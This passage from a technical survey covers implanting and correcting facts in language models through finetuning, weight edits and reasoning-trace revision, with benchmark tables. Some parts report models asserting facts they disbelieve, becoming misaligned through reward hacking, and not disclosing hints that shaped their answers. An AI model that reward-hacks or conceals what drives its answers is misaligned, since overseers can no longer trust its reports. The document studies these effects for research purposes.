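They compared document finetuning with an in-context edit and with AlphaEdit. For the in-context edit, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), and they used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they broke the universe context into single-sentence claims and made a separate edit for each.

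The first group of tests measured generality, or whether the model uses the fact where nobody mentions it. One of the facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The team tested it in three ways:

- **Downstream tasks:** The model writes code for a smart oven.
- **Causal implications:** The model describes the safety rules for a commercial bakery.
- **Fermi estimates:** The model makes a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at their working temperature.

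A second language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one. The in-context edit and document finetuning both carried over to all three kinds of question, though less well for egregious facts. AlphaEdit mostly failed to carry over. Finetuning on English documents also changed the answers to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, whereas edits with ROME and MEMIT had mostly failed to carry over between languages.

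The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it works best with short subjects and objects. A claim like the exact margin of a vote on an abortion amendment in Kansas does not fit that format well. Still, making more edits per claim did not help, so the result shows that AlphaEdit is a poor tool for complicated facts.

Other researchers found that beliefs spread less widely. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used probes on two small Llama 3 models. After the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on false baking instructions, its credence in the target claims rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but its average credence in 20 related statements fell from 0.47 to 0.45. The 3-billion-parameter model's credence in related statements rose by 0.27, but its credence in unrelated ones also changed. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training models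 on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed their attitudes on directly related questions, but not on tangential ones or in downstream tasks. Neither result contradicts Slocum and colleagues' findings, because the first study used much smaller models and the second measured attitudes rather than factual beliefs, but both show that training on documents doesn't guarantee Closure.

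### Challenges and internal evidence

The in-context edit did much worse when the team challenged the model. In one test, a prompt told the model it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact for four turns. Models with the in-context edit often gave up the fact, while models finetuned on documents mostly kept it, and some of them tried to change Claude's mind.

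A model with strong reasons to believe the 350°F figure may be right to drop a conflicting claim once someone questions it, as theories of non-prioritized revision allow. But a developer correcting a real error needs the model to keep the correction when a user objects.

Document finetuning also had trouble with egregious facts. A model trained on the inverse cube law violated Consistency by using the law to solve physics problems but identifying it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

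Probes gave similar results. Ordinary truth probes classified most facts implanted by either prompting or document finetuning as true, and the original facts as false. In a stricter test, the team implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one Llama 3.1 8B model, trained probes to separate truth from falsehood across many subjects, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. These probes detected most of the false facts. With document finetuning, they missed all the false events dated after the end of the model's training data and three of the five dated before it. Detection does not prove that the model disbelieved the facts, because the probes may have detected the style of the synthetic documents, which contain more words of surprise than ordinary web text.

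The probability the model assigned to a false claim before training predicted well how successfully the claim could be implanted, explaining about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. This resembles epistemic entrenchment, since claims are harder to implant when they conflict with firmly held beliefs. It also makes the recent events weaker evidence than they seem, because the false versions often stated that something surprising had not happened, and many were already plausible to the unmodified model.

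Even when the team put a notice on every document that it was meant to make a model believe something false, belief weakened only in the egregious facts. The training therefore comes close to satisfying the Success postulate regardless of the quality of the evidence. This is useful to a developer if the new fact is correct, but dangerous if the documents contain a mistake.

*How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* objects that current tests cannot distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is role-playing the belief. Slocum and colleagues partly answer this objection. Models that they told to pretend a fact was true did well on direct questions but badly when they also had to scrutinize their reasoning. When the team trained a model on chats that contained an instruction to pretend, and then removed the instruction, the model did not believe the fact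 at all. Document finetuning therefore differs from telling a model to pretend, but these tests might not detect a role that a model never drops.

### More time to think

A model that reasons before answering has more opportunity to detect conflicts between an implanted fact and its other beliefs. To test whether this weakens belief in the implanted fact, Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B and made it think for longer before answering. They asked for up to 30 steps, demanded increasingly rigorous analysis, told the model to simulate thinking for anything from five seconds to a working day, or fixed the number of thinking tokens. They also told it to look for contradictions. None of these methods consistently reduced belief in the facts at lengths up to 1,200 tokens, beyond which the model repeated itself.

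This may be because the model rarely abandoned the claim it adopted early in a trace. Whether that claim was true or false, the model switched to the other in at most 10% of cases. In some traces, it mentioned that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. When it did switch, it usually moved to the true claim if the false one was egregious, and to the false claim if it was plausible.

The correction held up better here than in the weight edits Ren and colleagues reported, where a model wrote the new name of a constellation and then reasoned its way back to Hercules. The documents had given Qwen a supporting story as well as a new first word for its answer. But the same stability means that longer reasoning may not catch a mistaken correction. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training does not reward models for questioning their own firm beliefs, and that later training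 might.

### Facts learned separately

When a model makes a Fermi estimate, it writes out intermediate steps, so its answer contains its own reasoning trace. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether models can combine newly learned facts without writing out intermediate steps.

The researchers invented 693 pairs of facts such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". All the people and places are fictional, so no model could have memorized the answer to "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on the two facts in separate examples, with 30 wordings of each. For 450 pairs, they also trained the models on the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps, to teach them how to combine facts. They tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

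The models recalled the individual facts perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two models whose answer probabilities the team could measure, the right answer was no more probable than an answer taken from a different question.

Biran and colleagues had suggested that models identify the bridge entity too late to look up the second fact. Balesni and colleagues tested this by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones, so that the lookups would happen in the right order. The model still performed at chance. Training a middle layer to represent the bridge entity did not help either. The order of the layers therefore cannot fully explain the failure with newly learned facts.

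They hypothesize that the first fact teaches the model to produce the bridge entity, "Hay", as an output, while the second teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input. The internal state that leads the model to write the name may not retrieve Hay's birthplace. Writing the name in a trace solves the problem because the output then becomes an input.

Models did combine facts without written steps under three conditions:

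- **Same training document:** The two facts always appeared together during fine-tuning.
- **Same prompt:** Both facts were in the prompt, mixed with ten unrelated pairs.
- **One old fact:** The model learned one fact by fine-tuning and already knew the other. For example, it learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala and already knew who created Scala.

In the third case, Llama 3 8B recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, and answered about 20% of the two-hop questions. Balesni and colleagues do not know why one old fact makes such a difference.

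Most corrections resemble the third case. For example, "The tower is in Rome" is new to the model, but "Rome is in Italy" is old. Some consequences should therefore appear in the model's immediate answers, but 20% is well below the roughly 65% that its knowledge of the old facts would allow. Questions that depend on two corrections are harder. Suppose one set of documents moves the tower to Rome and another changes Italy's currency back to the lira. On this evidence, a model might learn both facts and still be unable to answer which currency the tower's ticket office takes without first writing that the tower is in Rome.

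A model may therefore need a written trace to draw the consequences of a belief trained into its weights. Without a trace, it can satisfy Success for both corrections and still fail Closure. A developer could put both facts in the same documents, but would first have to work out which corrections will interact. The models in this experiment are weak by current standards, and Balesni and colleagues found signs that the gap between answers given with and without a trace shrinks in larger models.

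### Side effects

Document finetuning can also change beliefs and behaviour unrelated to the correction. Slocum and colleagues implanted the false claim that the ALS drug Relyvrio had performed strongly in trials and won unanimous approval. The model could then bring up the drug when someone asked for advice on a career in health policy. Adding web pages and tagging the documents reduced these irrelevant mentions but did not eliminate them.

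The small Llama models in *What happens when you train models on false facts* also became worse at telling truth from falsehood in general. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between average credence in obvious truths and in obvious falsehoods fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on the implanted fact. However, training on mathematics problems reduced the gap to 0.75, so false content is not the only possible cause.

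A more serious risk is that a model learns to assert a fact without believing it. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to mathematics problems. As the training answers became more wrong, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. The fine-tuned model wrote wrong answers but still gave the right ones a higher probability in multiple-choice questions.

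They then took 12 recent events and trained the model on a false outcome for each, using two versions of the training examples. For the first, they instructed a model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the outcome was true, along with its consequences, much as a universe context does. The second version produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. A probe showed that it also left less belief in the true outcome. Within the first version, misalignment increased with the amount of remaining belief in the true outcome (a correlation of 0.96).

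If this is right, a coherent story both spreads a correction to its consequences and makes the model less likely to become misaligned through asserting what it disbelieves. The survival of the old belief doesn't fully explain the misalignment, though, because the second version caused less of it even when the old belief survived to the same degree. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a true update can look just as false to a model with outdated knowledge, but all the updates in their experiment were false.

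*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama 3.3 70B on a much larger set of about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, and the documents explained that it helps developers find those flaws. The model still became broadly misaligned when it later learned to hack rewards. The implanted belief was partly a value judgement, so this result is weaker evidence about plain facts.

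### Moving a belief between checkpoints

Post-training turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* that document finetuning does damage because people usually apply it after post-training, which disturbs what the model learned in that stage. They found that this finetuning makes models treat invented things as real, which they call reality drift. After training on documents describing an AI model's behavioural quirks, such as promoting itself, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% probability of being real, up from 1%.

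Their remedy, grafting, trains the base model on the documents and adds the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant:

θ_grafted = θ_post + Δ

Here θ_post is the assistant's weights, and Δ is the change that training on the documents produced in the base model's weights. This approximates training on the documents first and then repeating post-training, without having to repeat it.

The table gives averages for five false facts in Qwen3-14B. Separation is the average probability of being real that the model assigns to real things, minus the average it assigns to made-up ones. To measure decisiveness, Nutter and colleagues estimated the probability P that the model prefers one item to another, and averaged |2P − 1| over many pairs. A model that chose at random would score zero. All values are multiplied by 100.

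| Model | Belief in the false facts | Capability | Separation | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Documents after post-training | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Same, stopped earlier | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

Grafting implants the facts slightly less strongly than the ordinary method but avoids most of the damage. Stopping the ordinary method early, at about the same level of belief, does not prevent most of the damage. Part of the difference may come from the training setup. When Nutter and colleagues put a tag on each document, as Slocum and colleagues did, most of the reality drift disappeared with the ordinary method too, though the trained behaviour also became weaker.

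A grafted change can also be reused. In the OLMo-3-32B family, Nutter and colleagues trained one change before post-training and added it to several later versions of the model. The change was a concern for animal welfare, not a false fact. Decisiveness held steady in the final chat model (63.4, against 61.3 without the change), while changes trained on post-trained versions lowered it to between 32 and 44. However, the grafted model showed the concern less strongly. A developer could in principle carry a correction from one release to the next, as long as both come from the same base model. A developer with many corrections would also need to know whether several grafts can be combined, which the team leaves open.

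## How a reasoning trace is revised at inference time

Weight edits and document finetuning both store a new fact in the model in advance and rely on the model to combine it with other facts later. Balesni and colleagues found that models combine separately trained facts far more reliably when they write out the steps. Trace revision changes those written steps and leaves the weights alone. The corrections sit in a list outside the model, and software adds the relevant one to the reasoning when a question depends on it.

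### From a stated fact to a checked step

With an in-context edit, the model still has to work out which other facts it needs to answer the question. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) added worked examples to the prompt. Each has a new fact, a multi-hop question, a "thought" that follows the chain of facts, and an answer. In one example, the new fact makes Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*. The question asks for the author's nationality, and the thought goes from Dawkins to the United Kingdom to "British". For each question, RippleCOT picks the five most similar examples from 20 candidates.

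On MQuAKE's invented edits, Vicuna-7B scored 20.6% with only the new facts in the prompt, 20.0% with the added instruction "Think step by step", and 87.3% with the worked examples. GPT-J scored 67.2%, 59.3% and 81.7% in the same three conditions. These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the worked examples come from MQuAKE itself and the prompt lists the edits that the question depends on. If the last fact in the chain is one of those edits, the prompt already contains the answer. When GPT-J wrote the examples from a description of the format, its accuracy was 69.5%, barely above the 67.2% it scored with the new facts alone.

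A deployed system might have thousands of corrections, most of them irrelevant to any one question. MeLLo, which Zhong and colleagues introduced together with MQuAKE, stores them as sentences in a searchable memory. The model works through a question one subquestion at a time. It tentatively answers each without consulting the memory, and a retrieval program then finds the stored sentence closest in meaning to the subquestion. If the model judges that the sentence contradicts its answer, it adopts the stored fact, and otherwise it keeps its answer.

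With only one case's edits in memory, MeLLo scored 38.9% on GPT-J, close to the 39.5% that the unedited model scored on the original questions when it wrote out its reasoning. With the edits of all 3,000 cases in memory, the score fell to 14.2%. On the stronger GPT-3.5, it fell from 52.1% to 30.9%. On MQuAKE's real-world changes, MeLLo's score with GPT-3.5 fell only from 91.1% to 85.5%, perhaps because that set has just 96 distinct edits, which makes retrieving the wrong one less likely.

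### EditCoT step by step

MeLLo corrects each answer before the model writes the next subquestion. EditCoT, which Wang, Su and colleagues (2024) describe in *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought*, lets the model finish a trace and then rewrites it. It uses the original model and an editor, which is a copy of that model fine-tuned to rewrite traces. The procedure has six steps:

1. The original model answers the question directly, then writes a trace that leads to its answer. At this stage a complete chain of steps matters more than a correct answer.
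2. Each step of the trace serves as a search query on the memory of edits. For MQuAKE, the memory pairs every old fact with its replacement, so the program searches the old facts and returns the new one.
3. The original model classifies the retrieved fact as contradicting the trace, supporting it or unrelated to it.
4. If the fact contradicts the trace, the editor receives the question, the old trace and the new fact, and writes a complete new trace.
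5. The program returns to step 2 with the new trace. It stops when it finds no more conflicts or reaches a fixed number of rounds. Each round handles one edit.
6. The original model reads the final trace and answers the question. Its prompt tells it to pay close attention to the trace, which often conflicts with what it believes.

Suppose the memory contains the correction that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and someone asks in which country the tower stands.

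| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Draft answer | France |
| Draft trace | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Paris is in France. |
| Fact retrieved for the first sentence | The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. |
| Conflict check | Contradicts the trace |
| Trace from the editor | The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Rome is in Italy. |
| Second round | No conflict |
| Final answer | Italy |

The editor removed "Paris is in France", which is true but no longer helps answer the question. A program that only replaced "Paris" with "Rome" in the first sentence would have kept the second, and the model might still have answered "France".

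The memory contains nothing about Italy, so the editor had to supply "Rome is in Italy" itself. The method therefore depends on the facts stored in the editor's weights. When Wang and colleagues applied EditCoT to GPT-4o, whose weights are not public, they used Llama 3 8B as the editor, so a much weaker model supplied some of the supporting facts.

In the published pseudocode, the loop ends as soon as a retrieved fact does not conflict with the trace. An irrelevant match for the first sentence could therefore end the process before it reaches a conflict in the second.

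### How the editor learns to rewrite

Wang and colleagues trained the editor on pairs of traces that diverge because of one fact. They generated the pairs automatically by having the model reason with and without documents.

The questions come from HotpotQA, a dataset of multi-hop questions based on Wikipedia. For each question, the model read five relevant Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote a trace of N steps and an answer. Then, for each k from 1 to N, it kept the first k − 1 steps and wrote the rest again without the paragraphs, starting with the first word of the original step k to keep it on the same topic. The researchers kept a pair of traces only if the two versions of step k contradicted each other and the final answers did too. The model then rewrote the original step k as a standalone statement.

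For example, suppose the question asks for a film director's country of birth. With the paragraphs, the model writes that she was born in Lyon and therefore in France. Without them, it writes that she was born in Geneva and therefore in Switzerland. The training example would then contain:

- the question
- the trace through Geneva, as the old trace
- "The director was born in Lyon", as the new fact
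- the trace through Lyon, as the output to learn.

Wang and colleagues started with 14,810 questions but obtained only 459 training examples with Llama 3 8B and 316 with Qwen2.5-14B, which were enough to train the editor. With Qwen, training on 50 examples gave 39.0% accuracy on a sample of MQuAKE cases, and training on all 316 gave 40.3%. The editor learns a general skill, so it needs no further training when new corrections arrive.

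### EditCoT's results on MQuAKE

The comparison includes two other methods. *PokeMQA* (2023) extends MeLLo with a trained classifier that predicts whether any stored edit applies to a subquestion. *Retrieval-enhanced Knowledge Editing in Language Models for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Shi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) presents RAE, which edits a knowledge graph instead of a trace. RAE searches the edited graph for facts that fit the question, prunes the results and puts the remaining facts in the prompt. The table shows each method's percentage of correct answers on MQuAKE-CF-3k, the set of 3,000 cases with invented edits.

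| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2 | 9.3 |
| Retrieved facts in the prompt | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| MeLLo | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| PokeMQA | 26.1 | 5.3 |
| EditCoT | 35.4 | 34.2 |
| RAE | 54.1 | 26.9 |

EditCoT did about equally well on both models, whereas PokeMQA and RAE did much worse on Qwen. MeLLo and PokeMQA need the model to follow a strict format from a few examples, and some models do this poorly. EditCoT also works on corrections that do not fit into a graph. On multiple-choice questions about changes in Chinese law, it scored 58.3%, compared with 47.2% for putting the retrieved text in the prompt. RAE could not run on that test and took more than 20 seconds per question on MQuAKE.

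Even EditCoT's 35.4% comes from a lenient test, which a model passes by answering one of three wordings correctly. The share of individual questions answered correctly could be as low as 11.8%. A model that answers "Italy" to one wording and "France" to the other two would pass, although it doesn't rely on the new fact across varied questions.

*DeepEdit* (2024) also reports that in the test set's original 3,000 cases, edits from other cases invalidate 998 of the reference answers. Wang and colleagues probably used this original version, because they list 2,785 edits and the corrected set has 2,764. The fault seems to have affected EditCoT's score little, because EditCoT later scored 36.0% on the corrected set with a similar model, Llama 3.1 8B.

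Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the method on 300 cases, where the full version scored 40.3% with Llama 3 8B. It scored 32.3% without the conflict check and 29.7% with the untrained model as editor. The stored edits are a better trigger for rewriting than the model's own uncertainty. An earlier method, which rewrites a trace only when the model's repeated answers disagree, triggered a rewrite in only 37% of cases on MQuAKE because models repeat outdated facts consistently. EditCoT triggered a rewrite in 95% of cases.

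EditCoT scored 45.0% on 300 cases with GPT-4o as the original model, less than five points above the 40.3% it scored with a much weaker model on a sample of the same size. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a rise from 35.4%, but that figure comes from the full set.

As the memory grew from the edits for one case to those for 300 cases, EditCoT's accuracy fell by about 20%, while that of MeLLo and PokeMQA fell by more than 30%. To measure locality, the team asked Llama 3 8B questions from the DUNE dataset about facts that no edit had changed. The model answered 65.2% correctly without any editing method, 59.7% with EditCoT, 58.0% with MeLLo, 45.6% with PokeMQA, and 34.3% with retrieved facts in the prompt. Since the weights were the same throughout, the editing procedure must have caused the losses, for example by letting an irrelevant edit into the trace.

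### The comparison with a belief base

A reasoner with a belief base can correct one listed claim and work out the consequences again. EditCoT does something similar for each question. When the model's draft concludes that the tower is in France, the editor removes that conclusion along with the premise that the tower is in Paris. The memory does not store the conclusion, so it needs no separate correction there. In AGM terms, this improves Closure without requiring anyone to list the consequences of the correction in advance.

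The likeness holds only for the facts in a trace, and these differ from question to question. The model may write "Paris" when asked where the tower was built, and "no" when asked whether it has been moved. The conflict check may pass each answer separately, although together they contradict the correction. In a revised belief base, the choice of which claim to give up applies to every later question. EditCoT keeps no record of such choices, so it can violate Consistency across questions.

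The memory of edits can also contain contradictions. Zhao and colleagues changed the same fact twice in 200 cases, as happens when a country elects one president after another. MeLLo's accuracy on GPT-J fell from 41.2% to 8.9%, which they attribute to conflicting facts in the memory. RippleCOT's fell only from 81.7% to 79.9%. The memory's operator can avoid this problem by deleting the earlier edit, which corresponds to contraction in a belief base.

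There are also three ways in which a revised trace can fail to reach the right conclusion:

- The new fact can change which steps the question needs. Suppose someone asks whether a tourist in Paris can visit the tower without leaving France. The draft trace needs only the fact that the tower is in Paris. Once the tower is in Rome, the trace also needs the fact that Rome is in Italy.
- Retrieval can miss the relevant edit or return the wrong one. *Consistency-Aware Parameter-Preserving Knowledge Editing Framework for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025) points out that when retrieval fails, existing methods often fall back on the model's unedited knowledge and contradict the edit.
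- The model may never write down the step that the edit concerns. If the draft trace reads "The Eiffel Tower is a landmark in France", a search may not find the correction about the tower's city.

Wang and colleagues describe a case in which EditCoT retrieved the wrong edit. An edit had moved the baseball manager John Farrell to FC Groningen, a football club, and the question was which sport his employer plays. EditCoT's first rewrite was correct. In the next round, the search returned an unrelated edit that changed the sport of another club, AGOVV Apeldoorn, to baseball. The conflict check accepted this edit, and the editor made Farrell the manager of AGOVV Apeldoorn. Wang and colleagues found only one or two errors of this kind in 200 cases.

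Missing steps were more common. In one case, an edit made Hong Kong the birthplace of association football, and the question was where the sport played by the Slovenian club NK Nafta Lendava originated. The draft trace gave the club's location, so no step matched the edit, and EditCoT left the trace unchanged. Wang and colleagues attribute such errors to the original model's reasoning, but any system that checks only written steps depends on which steps the model writes.

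### Planning the steps before inserting facts

A new fact can also disturb steps that should stay the same. The team behind EditCoT measured this in a later paper. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing*, took 300 MQuAKE questions and compared the reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B before and after the edits. They listed the relations used in each trace, such as "author of" and "citizen of". If one list has n relations and the other has m, the similarity is

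Σ sim(r₁ᵢ, r₂ᵢ) / max(n, m)

The sum runs over the positions in both lists, and sim measures how close two relations are in meaning. An edit in MQuAKE changes a step's answer but not its relation, so the similarity should be close to 1, but it never exceeded 0.65 for MEMIT, MeLLo, PokeMQA or EditCoT. After an edit, models sometimes stopped reasoning, changed direction or tried to resolve the contradiction.

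The measure exaggerates some of these disturbances because it compares relations by position. If a model adds one sentence of doubt at the start and then follows the original plan exactly, every later relation shifts by one place and the similarity falls.

Their remedy, DecKER, has the model plan its reasoning before it sees any edit. The model writes the steps with numbered blanks in place of the entities it would have to recall, and notes the type of each blank. For the tower, the plan would be "The Eiffel Tower is in (1, a city). (1) is in (2, a country)." DecKER then fills the blanks in order, using each step as a search query. It looks at the retrieval score S of the two best matches, d₁ and d₂, and applies two tests:

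S(d₁) > 1.5 and S(d₁) − S(d₂) > 0.1

If both tests pass, DecKER inserts the edited fact. If both fail, the model fills the blank from its own knowledge. If only one passes, the model judges whether the edit applies. In the example, the search supplies Rome for the first blank, and the model supplies Italy for the second.

A version that uses more compute writes six plans and keeps the three the model generated with the least uncertainty. It then fills in the blanks and chooses the plan whose entities best match their types. The table shows accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B.

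| Method | MQuAKE, invented edits (corrected set) | MQuAKE, real changes | RippleEdits, popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 6.8 | 44.1 | 8.4 |
| MeLLo | 11.0 | 57.7 | 25.8 |
| PokeMQA | 16.8 | 77.8 | 30.4 |
| EditCoT | 36.0 | 74.6 | 31.6 |
| RAE | 54.3 | 50.9 | 20.6 |
| DecKER, one plan | 57.8 | 80.9 | 46.6 |
| DecKER, six plans | 59.0 | 81.3 | 47.4 |

DecKER's gain over EditCoT is largest on the invented edits, at more than 20 points. Its 15-point gain on RippleEdits is also informative because that test has only one wording per question. But on the real changes with Qwen2.5-7B, EditCoT scored higher, with 74.5% against 70.8% for DecKER with six plans.

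RAE normally takes unedited facts from Wikidata, the database used to build MQuAKE's questions, which gives it an unfair advantage. In this comparison, Wang and colleagues made the model supply those facts itself, and RAE still scored 54.3% on the invented edits. They attribute this score to the graph's fixed set of relations, which leaves the model fewer ways to go wrong when it plans its steps.

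DecKER's plan cannot adapt to the new fact because the model writes the plan before it receives that fact. This works for MQuAKE, where the relations never change, but not for the question about the tourist in Paris. If the plan for that question has no step for finding the tower's country, it has no blank to fill with "Italy". EditCoT's editor can add the missing step because it rewrites the whole trace.

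### Finding the edit before splitting the question

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*, address the steps that models don't write down. They attribute this problem, which they call edit skipping, to a mismatch in granularity between the subquestions and the stored facts. Suppose the memory contains a new US president and someone asks where the First Lady was born. If the first subquestion is "Who is the First Lady?", it skips the step of identifying the president and may not match the edit. A subquestion can also be too fine-grained. In one test case, an edit placed Los Angeles in Asia, but PokeMQA generated a subquestion about which state the city was in and missed the edit.

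IRAKE searches the memory of edits before it splits the question. It retrieves the three edits most similar to the whole question, and the model picks the most helpful one, if any. IRAKE then shows the model the question that this edit answers, such as "Who is the president of the United States?", to guide its next subquestion. It withholds the answer at this stage because surprising facts tend to make the model doubt the premise. IRAKE also shows the model how it solved a similar question before. If a guided subquestion leads to no edit, IRAKE can go back and try without guidance.

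Liu and colleagues tested IRAKE on the 2,002 MQuAKE cases that remain after conflicts are removed. They also measured hop-wise accuracy, a stricter score from *PokeMQA* that requires every intermediate answer to be right as well as the final one. The table gives percentages for Llama 3 8B with all the edits in memory.

| Method | Final answer correct | Every step correct |
|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 14.3 | 7.3 |
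| PokeMQA | 36.8 | 25.0 |
| IRAKE | 55.2 | 44.8 |

About half of MeLLo's correct answers came without a fully correct chain of steps, so its accuracy overstates how often it reasons correctly from the edited fact. On the stricter score, which also requires the steps to be correct, IRAKE scores almost 20 points higher than PokeMQA.

Most of IRAKE's gain comes from guidance by the retrieved edit. Without this guidance, accuracy fell from 55.2% to 42.1%. When the guide contained the edited fact instead of the question, accuracy was 50.2%. Removing the solved examples lowered accuracy only from 55.2% to 51.6%. The small drop is reassuring because the examples may overlap with the test, since they come from a pool of 9,218 cases, the size of the entire MQuAKE set of invented edits. With its extra searches, IRAKE took 14.6 seconds per case, compared with 5.4 for PokeMQA.

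### Training the model to reason from edits

All these methods need the model to accept a fact that contradicts what it has learned, and it may not. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models that process images often acknowledge a stated edit in their trace and then reject it. Several recent methods therefore train the model to use retrieved edits. This training changes the weights once to teach the skill, rather than to store each fact.

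*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes CoT2Edit, which needs no separate editor. The researchers had another language model write traces that reason correctly from edited facts, given as triples or in ordinary prose. They fine-tuned the target model on about 2,000 of these examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning on the same examples and about 10,000 synthetic ones, rewarding correct answers and the right format. When someone asks a question, the system retrieves the most similar edit and adds it to the prompt before the model writes its trace. The model doesn't correct an existing draft, so CoT2Edit is closer to an in-context edit than to trace revision in the strict sense.

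On MQuAKE's multi-hop questions with Llama 3 8B, CoT2Edit scored 92.0% and EditCoT scored 78.7%. CoT2Edit also took less than half as long per question. EditCoT scored higher here than the 35.4% in its own paper because Fu and colleagues used a different metric, which scores the answer given the supporting facts, so these two scores are comparable only with each other. CoT2Edit had the advantage of training on 2,000 other MQuAKE cases, although the team removed overlapping combinations of entities and relations from the test.

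The training reduced CoT2Edit's locality. On unrelated questions from ZsRE, it scored 73.1%, while EditCoT and the same model without the training both scored 100%. Apparently, the trained model sometimes follows retrieved facts that have nothing to do with the question. The training also raised how often the model gave the edited answer when asked directly, from 59.3% to 93.2%.

Explicit reasoning may help a model ignore irrelevant facts. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) introduces Reason-KE, which also trains a model to reason from edits. The model's accuracy on multi-hop questions averaged 90.2% with written reasoning and 84.1% without. The difference was only 1.7 points when the prompt contained no irrelevant facts, so most of the benefit came from ignoring such facts. *Reason-KE++* (2025) added reinforcement learning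 on the reasoning process and gained about 5% more on average.

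## Whether the model follows a revised trace

Trace revision works only if the revised text causes the answer and the model does not return to the old belief as it continues writing. EditCoT can supply a trace that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the model might still answer "France" from memory, or continue with "Wait, the tower is in Paris".

### Whether a step causes the answer

A trace that mentions Rome and ends in "Italy" does not establish that the mention of Rome produced the answer. To find out, researchers change a step and see whether the answer changes. *Project Ariadne* (2026) puts this in the notation of causal inference. Let q be the question, s₁ to sₙ the steps of the trace, and θ the weights. The answer is a function of all three:

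a = f(q, s₁, …, sₙ; θ)

The intervention do(sₖ = s′ₖ) replaces step k with one that contradicts it. The model then writes the later steps again, and gives the answer

a* = f(q, s₁, …, s′ₖ, s*ₖ₊₁, …, s*ₙ; θ)

The model's answer depends on the question and the weights as well as the trace, so the model can ignore a revised step and answer from information stored in its weights. Answers also vary from run to run, so a tester needs to compare many runs with and without the revision.

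In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers asked models for lists and placed a hint at the start of the trace meant to make the model leave out an expected item. The question stayed the same, so any change in the list came from the trace. The hints changed the lists, but the models tended not to mention them when asked why the item was missing. On factual recall questions, *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that made-up intermediate facts in a trace lowered the chance of a correct final answer.

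The effect of a trace can be spread over many sentences. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They picked 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each, a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they copied the first sentences of that trace into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish the trace 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

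A trace can therefore still lead the model to a wrong answer after the original cause of the error is gone. This is another reason to rewrite the whole trace, as EditCoT does, instead of replacing one sentence.

### How reasoning models recover from changed steps

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested how often models return to their original answer after a disturbance. They took nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and collected 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models could solve. They cut each model's own correct trace at about 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of its length, made one of seven changes, and let the model continue eight times. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

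The table lists the seven changes. The last column gives their average effect on trace length, not counting the inserted text, for QwQ-32B, one of the strongest models tested.

| Change | What the researchers did | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step | Added a step from another model | +8% |
| Paraphrase | Had another model reword the whole trace so far | −44% |
| Random characters | Scattered them through the last step | +6% |
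| Unrelated text | Replaced the last step with a Wikipedia paragraph | +167% |
| Wrong step | Added a plausible but faulty step | +16% |
| False fact | Added an invented mathematical statement | +18% |
| Unrelated reasoning | Replaced the last step with the start of a trace on another topic | +35% |

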